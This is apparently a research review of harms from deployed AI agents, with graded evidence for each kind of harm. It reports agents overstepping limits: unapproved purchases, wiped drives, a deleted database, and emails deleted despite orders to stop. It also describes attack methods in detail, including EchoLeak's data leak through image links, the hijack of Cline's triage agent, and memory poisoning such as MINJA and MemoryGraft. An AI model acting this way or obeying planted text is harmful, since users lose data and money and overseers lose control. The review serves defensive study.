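In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees. Fowler had not explicitly told it not to buy them, but OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase, so the company's own safeguard failed.

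In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported that the agent's command to clear a project's cache had instead run on the top level of the D: drive and emptied it. This looks like a technical error. A separate complaint on Google's developer forum, titled *CRITICAL BUG*, describes the loss of a C: drive, including decades of personal files, while the agent had permission to run commands automatically.

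| Incident | What the user had said | What went wrong | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, February 2025 | Find cheap eggs | The agent also bought them | A $31.43 charge |
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes during the freeze | The agent changed the database anyway | Loss of live data, reversed by a rollback |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Clear the cache | The command hit the wrong location | Loss of the D: drive |
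| PocketOS, April 2026 | General rules, but nothing about this volume | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | A 30-hour outage, data restored |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Leave the original files alone | The script followed links into them | Loss of 48,218 files and the local history |

Destructive action without an attacker is a realized harm (grade 1). The PocketOS case alone establishes this, because the customer and the hosting company both confirm the deletion and the outage. The harm can also be much wider. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug and given an engineer's elevated access, took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed how its staff had set up the access, not the AI.

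The narrower claim about underspecified goals also reaches grade 1, but with less evidence than the number of wiped drives suggests. The PocketOS incident supports it, although the rule against guessing complicates that case. The Operator incident also supports it, though the loss was only the price of some eggs. The Replit incident and the technical errors do not support it. All five incidents would count as support if they were matched to the surveys by outcome.

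These reports don't show how often agents take destructive actions, because people post about a lost drive but not about the many cleanups that went well. Counts from incident collections have the same bias.

### Would questions or caution have helped?

Anwar and colleagues proposed that agents should ask clarifying questions when they are uncertain and otherwise act conservatively, changing as little as they can. They said nobody knew how well either approach would work in varied and unfamiliar situations.

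Agents do now stop to ask their users questions. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

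This is encouraging, since it suggests that Claude Code asks more questions when there is more to misunderstand. But the study counted only the questions that Claude Code asked. The damage comes from the times it should have asked but carried on, and there seems to be no good public figure for how often this happens.

The incidents show why agents can't easily be relied on to ask first. Asking about the volume would very probably have prevented the loss at PocketOS, and the agent's message to Crane conceded that it should have asked. But an agent has to recognize its uncertainty before it can ask about it, and this one acted as if the effect of the deletion were certain. Anwar and colleagues recognized this difficulty and called for research on models that can identify the limits of their knowledge.

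Asking first would have done little in the other two cases. Lemkin had already given his answer. If Claude Code had asked Craig whether it could delete the old mirror, he would have had good reason to say yes. The fault lay in how the script handled junctions, which would not have come up in a short question.

The easiest way to make an agent more cautious is to instruct it to be careful. In ToolEmu, an early test of this approach, a safety prompt cut GPT-4's failures by roughly two fifths, leaving about three fifths of them. PocketOS had rules of this kind in addition to Cursor's. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the barrier belongs in the access tokens and in the services that carry out deletions. Permission settings are one such barrier, but they have problems too.

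Anwar and colleagues also pointed to more formal methods. One is attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed for agents that learn by maximizing a numerical reward. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task. In simplified form,

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × the average over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. *Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could still pursue another goal *i* afterwards, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deleting a company's database makes many other goals harder to reach, so the penalty would be large. The method is appealing because nobody has to list what should stay the same.

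The penalty is hard to apply to language model agents because, as the survey notes elsewhere, they have no explicit reward function to adjust. It also depends on the agent's own prediction of what an action will do. At PocketOS, the agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and in Craig's project the script was meant to remove only a disposable copy. A penalty based on those predictions would have been small, and both deletions might well have gone ahead.

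A less ambitious remedy, which the survey doesn't discuss for agents, is to make deletion reversible. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, but the interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway extended the 48-hour window to that interface after the incident. Undo works whether the limit was unstated, ignored or lost in a bug, and the agent doesn't have to notice anything. Lemkin recovered the Replit data because a rollback existed, but Craig's only history was in the folder that the script was deleting.

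Wang and colleagues point out that what a user can stop or undo depends on how people deploy an agent as well as on the model. But deployment no longer offers this protection once an action leaves the systems that the agent's owner controls. For example, a hosting company can keep a deleted volume for two days, but nobody can take back confidential notes after a stranger has read them.

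## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Four of the five surveys listed indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads. Two other attacks use similar methods but have different victims.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack by who the attacker is and whose restrictions the attack defeats. In jailbreaking, the user defeats restrictions set by the company that made the model. In direct prompt injection, the user defeats restrictions set by the developer who built a product on the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a source of data that reaches the model, and the user is usually the victim.

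A customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken the model. A customer who gets it to reveal the shop's confidential instructions has carried out a direct injection. A seller who hides a sentence in a product description so that other people's shopping agents will recommend the product has carried out an indirect injection. News reports often call all three "prompt injection", which can make the indirect kind look more common than it is.

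### Instructions and data in one stream

The surveys attributed the problem to models receiving instructions and data in a single stream of text. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, where someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the form entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command.

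Language models have no separate channel of this kind. Developers mark whether text comes from them, the user or a tool, and they train models to give more weight to instructions from developers and users than to instructions in tool output. But this is a learned preference, and it can fail on text unlike the training data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned for this reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the problem may never have a complete fix.

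Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, so a blanket rule against doing so would not work. A coding agent should carry out the installation steps in a project's documentation, and an assistant asked to do whatever a colleague's email requests has to take its instructions from the email. The agent must therefore judge whether the user would want it to act on a particular text, and an attacker can imitate the signs it uses to decide.

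Later research supports the diagnosis. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives outside text the authority that belongs to the people it works for. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact categories deserve some caution.

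### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked data

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which planted text could make the assistant leak data.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions for Copilot are worded as if for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for such attacks. The employee does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches the mailbox and the company's files for relevant material and finds the planted email, which then enters the model's input alongside confidential documents.

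Following the email's instructions, the model picks out sensitive information from that input and puts it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's device automatically requests the image, and the request carries the information out. Microsoft had limited which sites Copilot could load images from, but the researchers found a permitted Microsoft service that would forward the request.

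The employee's control over what to do with an answer was no protection here, since displaying the answer was enough to send the data.

Microsoft fixed the flaw before the announcement and said it had affected no customers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 agent-related events, therefore records EchoLeak as demonstrated, not realized, although the paper it cites for EchoLeak has "real-world exploit" in its title. By the same reasoning, EchoLeak is grade 3. The registry adds that the attack needed no click on the malicious email but did depend on the user asking Copilot something.

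### Attacks with victims

Few victims of indirect injection have been documented. The clearest case involves Cline, a coding agent. Its developers had set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports, which anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub can file. This sorting agent had broad privileges on the system where it ran.

*Clinejection*, by Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, describes how an attacker could take over the sorting agent by planting an instruction in one of these reports. The attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's automated release system stored for reuse, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan says the flaw was open from December 21, 2025 to February 9, 2026.

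On February 17, somebody used a still-valid publishing credential to release an unauthorized version of Cline. According to grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), everyone who installed or updated Cline in the next eight hours also got OpenClaw, the personal agent, without agreeing to it. There were about 4,000 downloads.

The damage was limited. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records Cline's statement that it found no evidence of exposed user data. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who rated the impact as low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The same access could have delivered something much worse. (Poisoned packages as such are a separate risk. The injection matters here because it was the way in.)

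The link between the prompt injection flaw and the attacker's credential is an inference, because nobody has publicly identified the attacker and Khan tested the injection only on a copy of Cline's project. But the inference is a good one. The flaw exposed the kind of credential the attacker used, and a theft before February 9 would explain how the attacker could still publish after the developers removed the sorting agent. If the inference is right, thousands of people received software they had not asked for because an agent followed instructions written by a stranger.

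A larger loss, in May 2026, is a borderline case of prompt injection. Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency wallets, had automatically created one for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker sent a prompt in Morse code over X, and the two agents transferred 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker had first given the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr later said that about 80% of the funds had come back and that the rest was in dispute.

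The first step was a direct injection, because the attacker wrote to Grok openly. Bankrbot's step is closer to indirect injection, because it followed a stranger's instruction relayed by an account it trusted. It is also hard to say whom Bankrbot was acting for, since nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The theft was real, but it is weaker evidence for this risk than the Cline case.

### Planted instructions on the web

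Incidents with victims don't show how many people are trying. Several groups have therefore searched the public web for planted instructions.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 suspicious phrases and then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to about 15,300. About 70% of them were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

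Most of the injections had purposes other than theft. Site owners had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data on their own sites. The most common template across all the sources is a request for random numbers instead of a normal answer. Roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

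Contributors to other people's platforms, such as people posting job advertisements, accounted for 17.6% of the Common Crawl injections, and commenters for 1.8%. These small shares matter most for security because text planted on a site people already visit reaches agents that would never visit the attacker's own site.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarize affected pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps show where each piece of text belongs, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These results cover mostly crude injections and a simple task. A search for stock phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, whose instructions read like advice to a person.

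Google also searched for injections in Common Crawl, a web archive that leaves out most social media. It matched phrases, then classified the results with Gemini and had people review them. It found many pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and notices telling agents to stay away. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and some contained commands to delete a visitor's files, but these looked like experiments and were unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase may have been from a very low base.

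Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers were "actively" using the technique as a weapon. It identified 22 techniques on live sites for building or hiding the instructions. One scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 hidden injection attempts meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Injections on other sites were meant to trigger payments, leak data or destroy databases.

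The two companies disagree less than their tone suggests. Unit 42 could rarely see whether an attack had worked, so it rated severity by what the attacker intended. An injection it rated critical may therefore never have worked, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad-review system in real use. Both studies establish that attackers attempted injections on live pages, which is grade 2.

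By the summer of 2026, attackers' aims were more clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were also developing tools for such attacks.

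### Benchmarks and what they miss

Many published claims about defenses rest on two test suites from 2024. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 cases, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's instructions. GPT-4 did what the attacker wanted in 24% of them, and in nearly twice as many when the attacker's text was more forceful. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated services such as email and banking, and 629 cases that add an attack. It scores each case by the final state of the simulated accounts, so an agent that writes that it will send money to the attacker but does not send it passes.

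AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. A defense has to score well on both counts, because an agent that refuses to read any email is safe from injections in email but can't do tasks that require reading it.

Such suites test agents against fixed standard attacks, but a real attacker can adapt. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new attack written for that agent succeeded 81% of the time.

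### Training and filters

Anwar and colleagues suggested marking instructions and data with different tags and training models never to follow instructions under a data tag, but they doubted that the training would carry over reliably to unfamiliar text. In 2024 OpenAI researchers took this route with an "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's and both above the contents of a tool's output. StruQ, from researchers at Berkeley, came close to the survey's suggestion by reserving special markers for the trusted part of the input.

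Training barely restricts what the agent can do, but nobody can list the inputs on which the training will fail. The model still receives a single stream of text, and training only makes it less likely to follow the wrong part.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that inspects incoming text for planted instructions or checks the agent's proposed actions. It is easy to add to an existing product. The programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name in 2022, considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks practically worthless, because an attacker searches for the remaining 1% and needs only one success. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

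1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, that is about 63%. The objection is sound for a company that holds data worth stealing, but "worthless" goes too far for one that faces mostly clumsy, copied attacks like those found on the web.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including trained models, filters and special prompts. They adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. In a prize competition with over 500 participants, people broke every defense they attacked.

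These attackers had more attempts and better feedback than a stranger sending a single email, so the 90% figure does not estimate how often an attack on an ordinary user would succeed. But a criminal can buy the same product, practice on it in private and send the victim only an attack that worked, so a defense that fails against repeated attempts offers little protection against someone willing to practice.

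### Attack success rates in 2026

Figures from 2026 show large improvements in some settings and little security in others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, describes tests with an automated attacker that adapts over repeated attempts. None of the attacks succeeded in the coding tests. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attacker's success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards outside the model reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

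If the attempts had been independent, the formula above would have predicted a rate of 99% after about 24 of them. The actual rate rose more slowly, which suggests that every attempt failed in some test scenarios, while in others an attempt soon succeeded. If so, the average is less informative to an agent's owner than knowing which kind of scenario the agent will meet.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports lower success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. These rates are per attempt, so even at 0.5%, an attacker who keeps trying has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

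Good results in one test, such as the 0% in the February coding tests, do not carry over to other tests, even for the same kind of agent. In September, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had asked Claude Code to summarize a website and that the site got it to run the attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the behavior was working as designed.

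### Separating the plan from the data

Training and filters are meant to help the model, or a separate component, recognize an attack. In 2023, Willison instead proposed assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled and designing the system so that this does no harm. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but never the outside data. A second, quarantined model reads the data but can't use any tools. It stores its results in named variables, which the planner can pass along without reading. Anwar and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would work in practice or how much it would reduce performance.

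Suppose a user wants to send the engineering notes to a colleague whose address is in the meeting minutes. The planner writes three steps: open the minutes, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the notes to that address. If the minutes contain a planted command to delete the project folder, the system doesn't carry it out, because the planner never sees the command and the quarantined model has no tool for deleting anything.

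But the planted text could instead cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The plan would then run exactly as written and send the notes to the wrong person. Willison's design keeps planted text from changing which steps the agent takes, but not from changing the information used in those steps.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced a system called CaMeL. Here the planner writes a short program, and a specially built interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches labels to every piece of information, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each call to a tool, it checks the labels against a security policy. For sending a document *d* to a recipient *r*, the policy might be:

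allow send(*d*, *r*) only if *r* ∈ readers(*d*)

The labels follow the information as it moves. If the program combines *a* and *b* into a new document, then

readers(*a* combined with *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

so only people allowed to read both parts may receive the result. In the example, the attacker's address is not among the permitted readers of the engineering notes, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. The check is ordinary code. However persuasive the planted text is, the code does not process it as language.

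With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without them. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. The drop in completed tasks is modest for a guarantee that does not depend on recognizing attacks. This result answers the question the survey left open fairly clearly, at least for the kind of office tasks AgentDojo simulates.

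CaMeL's guarantee is only as good as its policies, which somebody has to write, and a policy that often asks the user for permission has the same problems as other approval prompts. CaMeL also restricts the agent's actions but does not check whether what it writes is true, so a planted sentence can still make the quarantined model give the user a misleading summary. In some tasks, the next step depends on the data. For example, a planner that is not allowed to read an error message cannot easily decide how to fix the error.

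Later designs try to keep the guarantee with fewer drawbacks or extend it to other agents. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), also tracks labels but lets the planner inspect some hidden variables in a controlled way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) collects simpler designs for agents with narrower tasks. In the strictest design, the agent picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result.

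Computer-use agents are harder to protect this way, because what to click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), a planner wrote out all the branches of a task before the agent saw any untrusted content, which stopped planted instructions from adding steps. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. An attacker could still alter what appeared on the screen to make the agent take the wrong branch of the approved plan.

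### Containment or a solution by design

Many people who run large products expect to manage prompt injection indefinitely. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". In December 2025, OpenAI took the same view of prompt injection in its Atlas browser and compared it with scams, which no one expects to eliminate. On this view, a company should keep finding new attacks, train against them, and limit what a successful one can do.

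One simple way to limit the damage is Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, which allows an agent to do no more than two of three things without supervision: read untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. EchoLeak needed all three, as did the attack on Cline, whose sorting agent read strangers' reports, could reach publishing credentials indirectly and could run commands. The rule would have prevented both, but it would also rule out the products that companies most want to sell. An assistant that reads its owner's email, can access their files and writes replies has all three abilities by design.

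The case for solving prompt injection by design starts from an analogy with SQL injection. Programmers defeated SQL injection by changing what a database entry could do, rather than by training databases to detect suspicious entries. CaMeL shows that something similar is possible for agents, and Nasr and colleagues' results are a strong reason to prefer this approach to another filter.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of agents in mind. When someone can write down an agent's plan in advance and specify who may receive what, developers can design the system to prevent the unauthorized actions that injections aim at, with drawbacks that many companies could accept. For agents that browse freely or repair unfamiliar code, no such design yet performs well enough to replace the ordinary kind, so containment is the remaining option. These include the coding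 and browser agents that came into wide use, so the argument for containment fits most current products better, even if it underrates what a redesign could achieve for the others.

Products on sale in 2026 were still vulnerable to prompt injection. Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and an agent's stored memory. So the surveys' claim that model input has no robust privilege levels still holds for the models themselves. Where robust levels exist, engineers have built them outside the model, in code that controls what the model's output can do.

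Indirect prompt injection counts as a realized harm (grade 1), mainly because of the Cline case. If the inference about the stolen credential is wrong, the grade would depend on Bankrbot's part in the cryptocurrency theft, and anyone who considers that a direct injection would have to lower it to grade 2. The small number of known victims is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for deleted files, which their owner soon notices are missing. An employee attacked in the manner of EchoLeak would have seen only an answer from Copilot.

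## Memory and long-running agents

An instruction hidden in a web page normally stops affecting an agent when the session ends. But many agents keep records between sessions, and some sessions are very long. What these agents read or do can affect their behavior much later, whether or not an attacker is involved.

Anwar and colleagues described this worry most fully. Language models adapt to whatever is in their input, and designs such as Voyager and Generative Agents also store useful material in an external memory for later. The survey argued that such an agent might keep gaining abilities, including dangerous ones such as manipulating the system that monitors it. It also argued that the agent might come to pursue unintended goals and that its learning might undo its safety training.

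This argument conflates an agent's improvement at its job with a drift toward less safe behavior. Either can happen without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The three security surveys focused instead on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that the agent later relies on, and that risk needs separate evidence too.

### How deployed agents remember

Using an agent does not normally change its model's weights, the numbers set by training. The software around the model supplies its memory as text. The research on undoing safety training that Anwar and colleagues cited concerned fine-tuning, which does change the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that learn through notes and records.

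Saved notes are the simplest kind of memory. The agent writes short text files, and the software loads them in later sessions. OpenClaw keeps notes of this kind alongside files of standing instructions, and the owner can edit both.

Other agents store a record of each finished task. When a new request arrives, the software searches the store for the most similar past requests and adds them to the input as examples. It may compare the words themselves or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

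A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session gets close to this limit, the software has the model summarize the work so far, discards the original conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Coding agents usually do it when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

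### Gaining ability

Voyager improved by saving programs in its memory and reusing them, but the cause of the improvement was uncertain. Anwar and colleagues noted that performance fell sharply when Voyager's developers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, but they could not tell whether GPT-3.5 was worse at learning from feedback or generally less capable.

The same difficulty affects the best-documented long-running agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius. In 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over the workplace chat. The shop lost money at first, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase.

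Claudius, the agent in *Project Vend*, had a tool for writing notes from the start, according to Willison. Between phases, Anthropic switched to newer models, added software that tracked customers and the cost of stock, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes, and its account does not credit the agent's own notes for any improvement.

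There seems to be no public evidence of a deployed agent acquiring a dangerous ability through its memory, so this part of the claim is at grade 4. Agents have become far more capable since 2024, but the large gains came with new models and tools, which developers can at least test before release.

### Drift in behavior

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom try Claudius for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the columnist who hosted the vending machine, described the result in an article republished by To Vima. The agent kept to its rules when it had a handful of customers, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a plainly fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity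 in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

A second version had a newer model and a supervising agent named Seymour Cash. This version enforced its prices for a while, until Long produced forged board minutes suspending all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the papers and made everything free again.

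Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent may have broken down because its context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals. That would be roughly the kind of drift the survey described. But Anthropic's own report gives more weight to the model's training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The episode with the made-up company rule fits this explanation better, because a false claim of authority can work on an agent even when its context window is nearly empty. The change of version doesn't show which explanation is right, because it cleared the history, brought in a new model and added a supervisor all at once, and any of these could have restored the prices.

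Although the money lost was real, this case was a test rather than ordinary use, because Anthropic had brought in the journalists to attack the agent and had added no special defenses.

A less famous episode looks more like drift, because no customer was pressuring the agents. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had chatted all night, ending in messages about "eternal transcendence". However, Anthropic connects this with a tendency it had already described in Claude models, so the long conversation probably brought out an existing habit. Firmer prompts eventually dealt with it.

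Controlled tests give better evidence that memory itself can weaken safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a mechanism it calls memory misevolution, in which an agent saves the runs that earned good feedback and retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it accumulated strategies from its own work. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Tests of a different memory design found unsafe behavior that never appeared when the same models had no memory.

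A plausible explanation is that an agent whose memory is full of completed tasks treats them as precedents for completing the next one. No attacker had written the memories, and the weights had not changed, so these results quite directly support the survey's concern about undoing safety training.

Drift through memory is therefore rated grade 3 (demonstrated only). No deployed agent is publicly known to have become more dangerous or misaligned through its own accumulated memory. Such cases could go unnoticed, though, because personal agents' memory files are private and owners would rarely compare an agent's behavior with and without them.

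### Planted memories

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory just by talking to it. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that store past requests together with the reasoning used to answer them. For example, an attacker might want a medical agent to give patient B's records whenever somebody asks about patient A.

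The attacker first asks an innocent question about patient A and adds a note that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange to its memory. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the note. The agent keeps repeating the false claim because it now retrieves its own earlier records as examples. Eventually its memory contains a normal-looking question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves that record and follows its reasoning to B.

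Attempts to plant a record succeeded 98.2% of the time across three agents, which handled medical records, online shopping and general questions. The planted records then misdirected an average of 76.8% of the victims' requests. The rate was 57% for the patient swaps alone.

The study's main weakness is its assumption that all users share one memory. A company-wide assistant might work this way, but a personal agent with its own files does not. The memory stores were also small. In one test on medical data, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of other users' requests rose from 25 to 100, although it hardly fell on two other datasets.

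In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used a document to plant memories in a data analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open-source framework, running on GPT-4o. When the agent ran code from a file that looked like project documentation, the code created a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records recommended shortcuts, such as skipping validation or uploading data to an outside site, and labeled them as safe. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned.

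This figure measures how often the agent retrieved bad advice. The reported results don't include how often it acted on that advice. The attack also requires an agent that runs code from a stranger's document. An attacker who can get an agent to do that could do damage immediately, so the memory mainly adds persistence.

Real products have the same weakness. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make ChatGPT save a false memory, which then caused its Mac app to send later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI closed that route. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies had tried a milder version through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The buttons opened an assistant with a prepared prompt that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

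Planted memories qualify for grade 2, seen in deployment, because of those attempts, but only barely, since many of the targets were chat assistants with few other tools. Chu lists a corrupted memory among three "production incidents" but names no product, date or victim, so the example cannot support a higher grade. Chu also found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions.

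### Instructions lost in a summary

The best-known failure of an agent's memory happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. It involved neither learning nor an attacker. Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox. She then gave it her real one and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk.

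Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and the messages. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

Accounts of the damage vary. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. In one comment, the agent wrote about moving old mail to the trash, where Gmail keeps it for 30 days, so some of it may have been recoverable.

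Yue blamed compaction. The real inbox filled the context window, and the resulting summary left out her instruction to wait. This explains the first deletions but not why the agent failed to stop, because she said she sent the stop messages after the compaction. The software may have held new messages until the current run ended. Yue was also unsure about part of the cause. She had removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

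Later tests have supported her main explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox and the same kind of instruction, using the compaction prompt involved in Yue's case. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the constraint (8%).

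In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found much the same with seven other models. None broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of trials, and in almost all of those the summary had dropped it. Chen made the summaries very short, so the rate in normal use is probably lower. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organization's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models learn in training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number.

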